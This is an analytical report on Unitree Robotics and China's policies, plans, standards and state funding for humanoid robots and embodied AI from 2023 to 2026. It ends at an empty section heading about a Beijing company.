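# Unitree Robotics and China's State Policy for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI

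## What Unitree makes and why the Chinese state wants embodied AI

Unitree Robotics is a Chinese company that makes humanoid robots and four-legged robots, commonly called robot dogs. Wang Xingxing founded it in Hangzhou in 2016. It has since become one of the world's largest makers of humanoids, and it listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in August 2026. The Chinese government has treated such robots as a national priority since 2023. Officials call the field "embodied intelligence", usually known in English as embodied AI. The term means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot.

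How much the government contributed to Unitree's success is disputed. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) reports that US congressman John Moolenaar accuses the company of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" and of threatening to bankrupt its American competitors. But Unitree's robot dogs were already cheap before Beijing had any policy on humanoids, in large part because of how and where the company builds them.

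### From XDog to the humanoids

Wang built a low-cost robot dog, XDog, for a master's thesis at Shanghai University, worked for about two months at the drone maker DJI, and left to start Unitree. The company's first product, a quadruped called Laikago, followed in 2017. The name combines Laika, the Soviet space dog, with *gou*, the Chinese word for dog, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). The early buyers were university laboratories, which until then had faced prices of $70,000 or more for a legged robot. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), Unitree's prices fell from $45,000 for the Laikago when it shipped in 2018 to $15,000 for the A1 in 2020, $2,700 for the most basic Go1 in 2021, and as little as $1,600 for the current Go2.

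Unitree's first humanoid, the full-size H1, came out in August 2023 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*). It cost roughly $90,000, and people close to the company described it to Knuhtsen and colleagues as essentially a quadruped standing on two legs. In May 2024 Unitree unveiled the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, at $16,000 (Oitzman, 2024, *Unitree Robotics unveils G1 humanoid for $16k*). Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that researchers generally paid more, between $30,000 and $50,000, but before the G1 hardly anyone could order a humanoid at all. The basic G1 now starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000), and the R1 Air, which went on sale in 2025, starts at 29,900 yuan. Comparable foreign machines cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

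Unitree's 2026 products include the GD01, a half-ton, nine-foot-tall machine that carries a pilot in its chest. In September, the company released the G1+, which has stronger arms and a movable neck, at 95,000 yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). In October, it released the H2-X, a version of the full-size H2 that runs for up to eight hours instead of three. Most of the robots Unitree has sold are still quadrupeds. It sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

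Nearly all of those humanoids date from 2025, when Unitree shipped more than 5,500 and, by its own account, ranked first in the world. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, notes that its closest rival, AgiBot of Shanghai, had shipped more than 5,100 robots by January 2026. According to ChinaTalk, however, some estimates put AgiBot ahead in 2025. The counts are hard to compare because some analysts include wheeled machines with a human-like torso and arms, which AgiBot sells, while others include only robots that walk. Some also rely on the companies' announcements and others on their own estimates. Even within one company, shipments can differ from sales. If Unitree's 5,500 shipments were all sales, only about 130 humanoids would remain for 2023 and 2024 together. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) gives humanoid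 revenue of 107 million yuan for 2024, which would then imply a price of about 800,000 yuan each, well above that of the H1.

Estimates of the total market are just as uncertain. Campbell gives Unitree a little over a quarter of it, while the production figures in Chang and colleagues (12,800 humanoids in China, about 90 percent of the world total) imply a share near 40 percent. A lead of a few hundred units in 2025 therefore means little. The gap looks wider for 2026 and favours AgiBot, which had 43 percent of global shipments in the first half and 28.8 percent in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research estimates cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

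### Why the robots are cheap, and whose parts they contain

The most expensive part of a humanoid is the actuator, the unit of motor and gearbox that moves each joint. Knuhtsen and colleagues put actuators at 50 to 70 percent of the cost of parts. *A Closer Look at a 18 Million Won Chinese Humanoid Robot* (Shin, 2026) describes a teardown of the G1 in which they made up 66 percent. Unitree designs its own actuators, which are unusually simple. Most robot makers pair a small motor with a gearbox that multiplies its turning force about a hundred times. These gearboxes need micron-level machining, and few firms make them well. Unitree pairs a larger motor with an ordinary gearbox whose ratio is under 20 to 1, which can be up to 80 percent cheaper and which many suppliers can make on standard equipment.

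The drawback of this choice is heat. A motor behind a 10:1 gearbox has to supply ten times the turning force of one behind a 100:1 gearbox to lift the same load. Turning force is proportional to current, and heat to the square of current (P = I²R), so the same motor would give off a hundred times the heat. Early G1s overheated after holding two or three kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, and then needed half an hour to recover. Unitree reshaped the magnets, packed more copper into the windings and added cooling at the pelvis. By mid-2026 the G1 could carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes.

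Unitree also benefits from being in China, where the electric-vehicle and drone industries already mass-produce the motors, batteries, sensors and encoders (which measure a joint's angle) that a robot needs. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese firms make up 63 percent of the key companies in the world's humanoid supply chain, and they think this lets hardware-focused companies like Unitree charge less than half what foreign competitors do. Samples of a new part arrive within a day, so a redesign takes weeks, while a Western firm may need months.

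Simple dumping, or selling below cost, is an unlikely explanation for Unitree's prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 88 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025 on humanoids but rose from 44 to 57 percent on quadrupeds, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. Executives told investors that in-house core parts were the key. Gross margin leaves out research spending, however, and does not show whether suppliers received their own subsidies.

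Unitree appears to use some American parts, though how many is hard to settle. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in March 2025, called the G1 "entirely decoupled from American components", which now looks too strong. *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reports that the brokerage China Post Securities took a G1 apart, valued its parts at 41,600 yuan and found mature components from the supply chains of Intel and DJI. Unitree told investors that imports make up about 20 percent of its purchases, but did not name them. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and supply-chain risk, examined the suppliers listed in Unitree's prospectus. One sells Unitree modules of "certain international" brands, and the only such brand in its online catalogue is Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer on which a robot runs its AI. Another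 distributes Intel's depth cameras, and a third deals in American and European power chips.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Kharon that even 20 percent understates the dependence. His *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (2025) describes a Chinese supplier of gearboxes for the G1, but also an industry that imports about 90 percent of the machines for making one important class of gearbox, mostly from Japan. Such a gearbox is Chinese by country of origin, though the supplier could not easily make it without foreign tools. A measure that counts only the origin of parts and a stricter one that includes the tools can both be accurate, but the stricter one is more useful to a company worried about export controls. The weakest point is computing. Unitree trains its robots' movements in Nvidia's simulation software, and in June 2026 Nvidia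 announced that its newest robot computer, Jetson Thor, would go into H2s for research institutions. For now, Nvidia's chips and software are much harder to replace than motors, which many Chinese companies could make.

### Athletes and workers

Unitree is famous for robots that dance, box and somersault. In August 2026 it showed a humanoid called Superman, which runs at 12.66 metres per second and jumps two metres from a standing start, according to company figures reported in TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026). Global Times's *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the H2-X performs martial arts and lifts the front of a car.

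These are real feats of motors and balance, but they are weak evidence that a robot can do a job. Engineers can rehearse a somersault endlessly in simulation, and the robot needs almost no information about the room to perform it. To clear a table in a strange kitchen, a robot must recognise objects, interpret a request and recover when something slips, and training data for these skills are scarce. Chang and colleagues call the popular videos misleading because the robots seldom act on their own and instead follow a program or are steered remotely by a person. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who are far more optimistic about Unitree, estimate that at most about 250 of its humanoids went into productive pilots or deployments in 2025, under 5 percent of the year's shipments. Those robots mostly carried light boxes, and in most cases a human operator was steering them.

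Wang told Campbell that this will change with the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids, when a robot can carry out 80 percent of the spoken requests it receives in a setting that is 80 percent unfamiliar to it. After that, he thinks, commercial use can gradually spread. The test is loose, since it is unclear what makes a setting 80 percent unfamiliar, and it leaves out speed. A factory would also be unlikely to accept a robot that fails one task in five.

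In July 2026 Wang expected humanoid AI's "ChatGPT moment" in two to ten years. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) reports that he repeated this forecast in August, adding that Unitree had held back from large-scale deployment because its robots could not yet compete with people across a wide range of tasks. By October he had shortened the forecast to one or two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was trying out on its robots with results he called very good, and said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". As the head of a newly listed company, Wang has an incentive to sound hopeful, and he gave no score on the 80 percent test. But the company's spending is consistent with his forecast.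 Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that its research costs rose 250 percent in the third quarter.

### What the state hopes to gain

The best-documented motive is industrial. Over the past five years, Chinese factories have installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and in 2024 Chinese makers supplied over 57 percent of the Chinese market. Most of these robots are fixed in place and repeat one task. Robots that could move around and switch tasks would extend automation to the remaining work, and China could build them largely with parts from its own car and electronics industries. Chang and colleagues connect this industrial motive to the leadership's wish to keep whole industrial chains inside the country and to have digital technology serve the "real economy". They also see possible uses in surveillance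 and the armed forces.

Officials also want robots to make up for a shrinking and increasingly expensive workforce. But robots may take jobs from people who have little to fall back on. China has nearly 300 million migrant workers, typically in precarious jobs and without a safety net, and youth unemployment is around 17 percent. Several of the studies that Chang and colleagues review conclude that AI will destroy Chinese jobs much faster than it creates them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, responded to such concerns in an August 2025 document, inviting citizens to think of AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution". This is a weak answer because it leaves open who would support workers replaced by robots. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, shows signs of closer attention to job losses, but Chang and colleagues see no intention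 of building a welfare state.

The threat from humanoids is small for now. The founder of UBTech, another leading Chinese maker, says they are only half as efficient as people. Price is no longer the main barrier, at least for Unitree. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid costing 160,000 yuan would pay for itself in two years if it replaced a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. Unitree's basic G1 already sells for about half of that 160,000 yuan, but factories are still not buying it in bulk because it cannot do the worker's job. If Wang's forecast is right, the labour question would become urgent during the current plan.

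A more ambitious motive is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that many in China see giving AI a body as a route to AGI. Proponents reason that language models learn from descriptions of the world, so their words are not grounded in experience, whereas human intelligence developed through interaction between brain, body and environment. They also argue that a machine that acts in the world can test its beliefs against real constraints, never runs out of new data, and can pass on what it learns to other machines. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has called embodied AGI "the next step of large language models", and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences considers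 embodiment the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

It seems clear that many Chinese scientists hold this view, but less clear that it drives the state, since most of the statements come from researchers whose field stands to gain. The view does appear in some official sources. In 2023 the Beijing city government listed embodied intelligence among new paths to general AI, and a 2024 guide from the national standards library grades embodied systems on a scale that ends in AGI. But Wang's experience with GPT-6 fits the theory poorly, because in that case the general model came first and the robots are drawing on it.

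Unitree has still adopted AGI as a goal. In its listing documents, translated by ChinaTalk, the company invites investors to help "realize humanity's ultimate dream — AGI", and it allocated nearly half of the money it planned to raise to AI models. It defines AGI as human-level ability in any intellectual task, including in unknown environments, and does not include a body in the definition.

The central government sets the direction for embodied AI, but most of the money comes from cities and provinces. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued guidance on humanoids in 2023, and the five-year plan now lists embodied AI among the industries of the future. These documents set priorities for officials but provide little money to any particular firm. Cities and provinces write the priority into their own plans, as about ten had done soon after the premier named it in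 March 2025, by the count in Hannas and colleagues. They then offer investment, test sites, discounts for buyers or grants that can cover up to 30 percent of a project. Companies compete for this support, and cities compete with one another to attract them. Cities sometimes act before the central government, as Beijing's city government did in May 2023, six months before MIIT. The central government also doesn't pick a single winner at the start. About 150 Chinese companies now make humanoids, by the NDRC's count, and an NDRC official has publicly warned that such a crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research.

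## National plans and targets from 2023 to 2026

### The 2023 guideline

MIIT set out its goals for humanoid robots in a guideline dated 20 October 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023). *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (Ma, 2023) reported that the ministry released it on 2 November. Guiding opinions are neither laws nor budgets. The Chinese text on gov.cn, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, presents humanoids as potentially the next disruptive product after the computer, the smartphone and the electric car.

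The technical part divides the robot into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and "limbs". The brain is a large AI model that interprets the surroundings and decides what to do, and the cerebellum is the software that coordinates movement. For the limbs and body, MIIT wanted dexterous hands, light skeletons, dedicated chips, longer-lasting batteries and sensors for sight, hearing, touch and smell. It also asked for a basic "public version" of a humanoid that developers could adapt to different jobs, and for cheap, precise or rugged specialised robots. The drives could be electric, hydraulic or a mix. The list was broad enough to leave most design choices to companies, which was sensible when nobody knew what would work.

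MIIT's list of uses starts with dangerous or restricted places, where robots could guard important sites, handle explosives or help in rescues. In manufacturing, MIIT gave priority to electronics and cars, and wanted demonstration production lines in those industries. It also hoped robots would be used in medicine, housework, farming and logistics.

In the guideline's short safety provisions, MIIT called for robots that do no harm to people or their surroundings, better protection against hacking and data leaks, and risk assessments of whole machines, key parts, software and algorithms. It also called for research into ethical standards. But the guideline contains no safety thresholds or penalties, and it doesn't specify who should carry out the assessments.

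MIIT wanted China to be mass-producing humanoids of an internationally advanced standard by 2025, with a secure supply of core parts and demonstration uses in all the main fields. It also wanted two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters by then. Its goals for 2027 are vaguer: a safe and reliable supply chain, overall strength at the world's advanced level, and an industry large enough to be an important new source of growth. To meet these goals, MIIT encouraged local governments to write their own measures, pointed to an existing fund for upgrading manufacturing, and promised to help leading companies list on the stock market.

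### What became of the 2025 goals

Mass production was the easiest goal to meet because MIIT set no target number of robots. Xinhua's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026) reports more than 140 manufacturers and over 330 models. It puts 2025 shipments at about 17,000, well above the production figure of 12,800 given by Chang and colleagues. The two figures probably reflect different definitions of a humanoid, but either would count as mass production by any ordinary standard.

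China also has clusters of leading robot companies, which Chang and colleagues find around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Pearl River Delta. Unitree and AgiBot probably sell enough to count as companies with global influence, but MIIT specifically wanted "ecosystem" companies, a loose term for firms that others build their products around.

The supply of core parts is less secure than MIIT wanted. Three foreign companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, provide 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning, according to Chang and colleagues. They also cite a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in key components such as motors and gearboxes, which gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B and the United States a C. The same ranking puts American companies ahead in computing and data processing. So the mechanical hardware of the best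 Chinese humanoids may be at an advanced international level, but it is harder to say the same of their AI.

MIIT does not appear to have published its own assessment, and the guideline's wording would let officials call almost any outcome a success. Even where China clearly met a goal, that is weak evidence that the guideline had an effect, because work on humanoids was already under way. Unitree released its first humanoid in August 2023, two months before the date on the document.

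### From the premier's report to the five-year plan

Embodied AI then appeared in documents with more authority than a single ministry's guideline. In January 2024, MIIT and six other bodies issued joint opinions on "future industries" in general, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024). The larger step came in March 2025, when the premier's annual government work report to the national legislature listed embodied AI as a field for faster development. The report awards no contracts, but local officials read it closely.

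In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its opinions on "AI+", an initiative to spread AI through the whole economy. The document includes robots among "intelligent terminals", devices through which people use AI. Ministries then wrote versions for particular industries. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing"* (2026) translates the manufacturing version, which is dated 25 December 2025 and was posted online on 7 January 2026. Its issuers include SASAC, which oversees companies owned by the central government.

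According to Chang and colleagues, this manufacturing plan and an earlier programme called "Robot+" aim to create pilot lines for humanoids and to double robot density in Chinese factories by 2030. The density target does not guarantee large humanoid sales, because China could meet it without any humanoids by installing more fixed industrial robots. It makes more than half a million of these a year.

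The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, gives embodied AI its highest rank so far. It is one of six top-priority future industries for 2026 to 2030, according to the policy briefing *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. Because a five-year plan guides officials across the whole government, cities that want to spend money on robots can cite it for the rest of the decade. The central government has also set up a national venture fund that can invest in robotics and other new technologies. The plan does not specify who should buy the robots. A much less prominent document gave the most concrete answer three months later.

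### Standards as a way to shape the market

MIIT began writing common rules for robot makers before it turned its attention to buyers. In November 2025 it set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with Wang Xingxing of Unitree as one of the vice chairmen. Other companies also have seats. In an announcement cited by Chang and colleagues, a Beijing development zone listed five company representatives on the committee.

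The committee's first major product was a framework for future standards, released in Beijing in February 2026. It covers the robots' whole life cycle and includes core technologies, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). One branch regulates how companies handle data and how they train and deploy the robots' AI models, according to a summary from the People's Government of Hunan Province. In August, MIIT issued a draft proposing at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that MIIT wants more than 200 companies to apply them. There are fewer humanoid makers than that, so suppliers or users would also have to take part.

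Many of these standards would help both robot makers and their customers. Companies struggle to share training data because their robots differ so much in hardware and software. Shared standards would also let a factory use the same equipment with robots from two makers. Common tests would help buyers who have only seen promotional videos.

But standards can also let the state decide which companies stay in business. If MIIT's committee defined five grades of ability and state companies bought only from the top two, makers in the lower grades would lose a large group of customers, even though no law had closed them down. The August draft proposes a method for grading robots and defines a humanoid as a machine that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". Robots that depend on a remote operator might not meet that definition. Chang and colleagues think the committee's work may force out weaker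 firms.

In June 2026 the standards committee led the launch of a platform that can give every humanoid a unique identity from development to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). This would make it easier to trace a faulty robot and its owner, and may also let the state monitor individual machines more closely.

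Wang's seat gives him a say in tests that both Unitree and its competitors may have to pass. This is a conflict of interest, though a common one, since standards bodies in most countries rely on engineers from the companies they write rules for. The conflict would matter more if the final standards favoured Unitree's designs, but most of those standards do not exist yet.

### The 2026 deployment campaign

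On 3 June 2026, MIIT and SASAC launched a campaign to use robots in real workplaces. Their notice is much more specific than the 2023 guideline. It addresses the industry departments of ten provinces and cities, including Unitree's home province of Zhejiang, and relevant companies owned by the central government. Each region must select at least 20 workplaces and each company at least ten, according to the text in iFeng's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). The workplaces can be factory stations, shops, hospitals or emergency sites.

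For every workplace, the user and a robot maker form a consortium with AI developers, parts suppliers and research institutes. The user gives access to the site, provides data about the work and sets measurable goals. The robot maker trains its robots there until they can do the job. The user or an outside body then checks their success rate, safety and cost. If a robot passes, the province or company is supposed to deploy it at similar sites. Work plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November.

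MIIT's explanation of the campaign, *实景实训推动人形机器人从"能用"跨越到"好用"* (2026), describes the aim as a move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode". Under the campaign, provinces and central companies should support the work through special funds and government rewards, and MIIT and SASAC will favour successful regions and firms in later policies, standards and projects. Instead of buying robots, users can lease them or pay according to what they achieve. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) describes testing and deployment as a requirement for local governments and state companies. The notice carries particular weight with these companies because SASAC oversees them.

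The campaign's notice calls for over 100 valuable uses and the "capacity" to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) presents the second figure, the campaign's most quoted, as a goal of more than 10,000 working humanoids by the end of the year. The consultancy Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) gives a similar account. However, an official could claim such capacity with far fewer robots in place. The notice also covers four-legged robots, which would suit Unitree, since most of what it sells is robot dogs.

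The Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a planning form for participants, illustrates the intended scale with the example of a factory that tests battery packs, where workers plug in connectors carrying several hundred volts. In the example, ten robots are to take over this work by November. Each must recognise the connectors at least 98 percent of the time, position them to within half a millimetre, finish within 15 seconds and succeed in at least 99 percent of attempts. This is far stricter than Wang's 80 percent, but a factory might want a stricter standard still, because a robot that only just met this one would attempt 240 connections an hour and fail at two or three of them.

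If ten robots per workplace were typical, the 200 sites required of the ten regions would use 2,000 robots. To reach 10,000, about 80 central companies would have to contribute ten sites each. That is possible in theory, but early deployments were much smaller. AgiBot, for example, ran its robots for eight hours on a real tablet production line and then planned to expand to 100 units in the third quarter, according to Xinhua. The campaign's final reports were due only days ago, and consolidated results do not appear to be public yet.

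Humanoid production in China is rising quickly. On 19 October, Wei Wei, an MIIT official, announced that the country had produced more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June. Zhang (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, reports that Wei expected more than 100,000 for 2026 as a whole. It is unclear whether the 40,000 covers only the first half of the year or all years so far. Factories would need to make another 60,000 by December in the first case and well over 70,000 in the second, where at least 12,800 of the 40,000 would date from 2025. Either way, output in 2026 would be several times that of 2025 and far more than the campaign could absorb, so most of the robots would need other buyers.

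### The overcapacity debate

The NDRC had worried about this before the campaign began. In November 2025 it warned about some 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products, and promised evaluation systems and better rules for entering and leaving the market. But the gov.cn report of that briefing also includes a State Council research centre's forecast that the embodied AI market will reach 400 billion yuan in 2030 and exceed a trillion in 2035. Companies and mayors who read both could reasonably give more weight to the forecast than to the warning.

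The NDRC repeated its warning on 28 August 2026, when its spokesperson, Li Chao, urged governments and companies to build on their local strengths and stop blindly following trends, as Cheng (2026) reported in *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market*. Such imitation was already evident at the training grounds that local governments and companies have built to collect data for robots. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), co-written by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, found that many of these sites set up the same tasks, produce limited data and have no lasting business model. MIIT and SASAC seem to share the concern, since they told regions and companies in a June notice to avoid choosing the same kinds of workplace.

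However, there is a good case for letting all these companies continue. Chang and colleagues point to electric vehicles, where many Chinese makers with state support first learned to build cheap cars, gradually became technically competent, and are now ready to compete in the world market. Something similar may be happening with humanoids. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) describes prices falling sharply as production surged. The 150 companies also differ more than the NDRC's warning implies, since some concentrate on movement and others on AI models, parts or software tools. It is too early to say which of these approaches China could do without.

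The comparison with cars is weak because the main obstacle for humanoids is their limited ability, and a lower price only partly makes up for that. A cheap electric car could already do what its buyer wanted, so every price cut brought in new customers. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) acknowledge that their humanoids still struggle with tasks that require intuition or depart from a programmed routine. The brokerage Haitong International likewise told investors that the main constraint has moved from mechanics to understanding, decision-making and adaptability. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production is running ahead of proven demand.

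Competition has probably helped the hardware more than it will help the AI. Cheaper robots let more laboratories experiment, but a price war reduces research budgets, as the NDRC warned. Chang and colleagues see many firms "burning money" in a business that isn't ready for wide commercial use. According to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*, the head of the research firm GGII expects that shakeout because both funding and sales are falling short. The electric-car industry also had failures and became stronger. How many robot makers close will depend partly on the cities that have invested in them, which may prefer to keep weak local companies in business.

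## State funds and subsidies in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou

### How cities pay for robots

Chinese cities support robot companies by buying shares in them, covering part of their costs and building facilities for them to share. Buying shares involves the largest sums. Government guidance funds buy the shares directly or through smaller sub-funds with professional managers. The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* on government investment funds (2025) let a government put up all the money or raise some of it from "social capital". CSET's translators explain that this term covers any money from outside the government budget, including that of state-owned companies and state banks. The city can later sell its shares. Some funds must also invest a set proportion of their money locally, a practice the State Council now discourages.

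A research grant gives the city no shares in the company. In August 2023, Beijing promised up to 30 million yuan for work on technical bottlenecks, according to the Chinese government's website. Suzhou's measures for embodied AI robots offer up to half of a project's costs, capped at 10 million yuan. Cities usually want local activity in return. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, supports only robots that a company designs or makes there, according to the Longgang District government's *2025年龙岗区具身智能机器人应用扶持项目申报指南*.

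The central government subsidizes interest on bank loans to smaller private firms in fields that include industrial robots and AI. Under the Ministry of Finance's *关于实施中小微企业贷款贴息政策的通知* (2026), it pays 1.5 percentage points of interest for up to two years on loans of up to 50 million yuan, so a firm can save at most 1.5 million yuan. Few robot start-ups have a project large enough for the city of Beijing's own loan subsidy. It pays up to 50 million yuan a year for three years on strategic projects of more than a billion yuan, according to Sun and Nye in *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*.

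Some cities also try to create customers. The consultancy APCO's *Embodied AI: China's Bid to Shape an AI-Powered Future* (2026) lists Shanghai among the places that subsidise projects or discount humanoids for buyers. Beijing and Longgang also pay the maker when a new robot gets its first user. Longgang covers half the production cost of a robot's first sale, up to 500,000 yuan per company a year. These payments help a company get its first reference customer, but unlike a buyer's discount, they give the customer no direct reason to order more.

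Shared centres save young companies from buying equipment they would seldom use. In April 2026, Beijing opened 50 trial production and testing sites in robotics and seven other fields to outside companies, Wang reported in *北京50家制造业中试平台对外开放*. Cities also help companies prepare to list on the stock market. This costs the cities little, and venture funds in China, including state ones, sell their shares mainly through listings.

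### Becoming a little giant

Many of these benefits are easier to get with a certificate from MIIT's three-level system for small and medium-sized firms. A company first qualifies locally as an "innovative" firm, then at provincial level as a "specialised and sophisticated" one. The top level is the national title of "little giant", which Unitree holds. It is for firms that have mastered a technology needed to fill a gap in an important supply chain.

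According to Sun and Nye, firms certified as little giants can receive cash rewards, lower income tax, cheaper bank credit and more years to offset past losses against tax. They also get extra points when they apply for research grants and priority in government purchasing. Direct funding is modest, with central programmes in 2021 and 2024 providing several million yuan to promote little giants' technology. The title probably matters more as a signal, because banks and local officials without technical knowledge can rely on MIIT's judgement. Cities can also set targets for the number of certified firms. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's draft robot plan, *北京市机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2023—2025年）（征求意见稿）*, set a goal of 100 little giants by 2025.

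### The trillion-yuan venture fund

The largest figure in discussions of Chinese robot policy is the 1 trillion yuan of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched on 26 December 2025. The central government is providing 100 billion yuan and hopes that local governments, state-owned companies and private investors will provide the rest, as *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) explains. The state's eventual share could therefore be well above a tenth, but Chang and colleagues are wrong to write that the state "allocated" the whole sum over 20 years. The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its shares.

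The money passes through three levels. The national fund invests in regional funds for the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. These regional funds invest in sub-funds that buy shares in companies, and can also invest in some companies directly. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports a plan for more than 600 sub-funds averaging at most 1 billion yuan each. Six hundred would hold no more than 600 billion yuan, so the trillion must be based on many more sub-funds or include money that others invest alongside them.

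Reports differ on the size of the three regional funds. Ouyang puts their total at over 50 billion yuan, whereas China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025) gives over 50 billion yuan for each. The second figure seems more likely, because otherwise the three funds together could be smaller than the central government's contribution.

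Robotics is one of many fields the fund covers. Xinhua's official launch report, *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), lists chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace, AI and future energy. The state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian adds embodied AI, hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G. The sub-funds must put at least 70 percent of their money into young companies, mostly no later than their first large funding round (Series A). This rule excludes most of the famous humanoid makers from the bulk of the money, but their future competitors could still qualify.

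The central government's contribution averages 10 billion yuan a year over the ten investing years, for all these fields. Embodied AI companies alone raised over 30 billion yuan from all investors in the first quarter of 2026, by a count that Sun and Nye cite. The fund may still matter to start-ups that private investors consider too risky, but it can hardly explain the current boom.

Spending also started slowly. At the launch, the regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 projects. By March 2026, the Beijing-area fund had signed contracts with four sub-funds and one company and made its first payment, according to GMT8 Press's *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds* (2026).

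### Beijing

Beijing started early and offers the widest range of support. In June 2023 it issued a robot plan for 2023 to 2025 that aimed for 100 advanced products, 100 uses and more than 30 billion yuan in revenue from the city's robot industry, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Reveals Plan to Boost Local Robot Industry* (2023). China Electronics News's *政策助力机器人驶上快车道* lists the goals of the next plan, for 2025 to 2027, as at least 50 core companies, production of more than 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. By June 2026 Beijing had more than 30 humanoid makers, according to China Daily's *Beijing targets humanoid robots as priority industry*.

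Much of this activity is in E-Town, a development zone in southeast Beijing. In November 2023 a group of companies that make robots, parts and AI models founded a humanoid innovation centre there, as Xinhua reported in *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023). The centre has since produced two shared platforms, Tiangong and Huisi Kaiwu, which let companies that build on them skip some basic engineering. It also led the drafting of China's national standard for humanoid motion control and co-led three others, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). E-Town also has a store that sells and leases robots and supplies spare parts, and the zone plans to add robot-themed restaurants and hotels, according to China Electronics News's *各地密集施策 助力机器人产业精细化发展* (2026).

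Beijing makes some of its equity investments through the Shougang Fund, which the city set up with a state-owned steel group. The fund has assets of about 100 billion yuan and has backed nearly 1,000 projects in many industries over more than a decade. In 2024 it invested in an early round for the humanoid maker Galbot, which by late 2025 had raised about $800 million and was worth $3 billion. The city also created a fund specifically for robots, which has invested as far away as Hangzhou.

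The Bureau of Economy and Information Technology administers most of Beijing's grants and vouchers. Its director also heads the city's defence science office, so Sun and Nye conclude that every firm in the system is within "organizational reach" of the defence establishment. Sharing a director would make cooperation easier to arrange, but it doesn't show that any company's robots or technology went to the military.

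### What one Beijing company could claim

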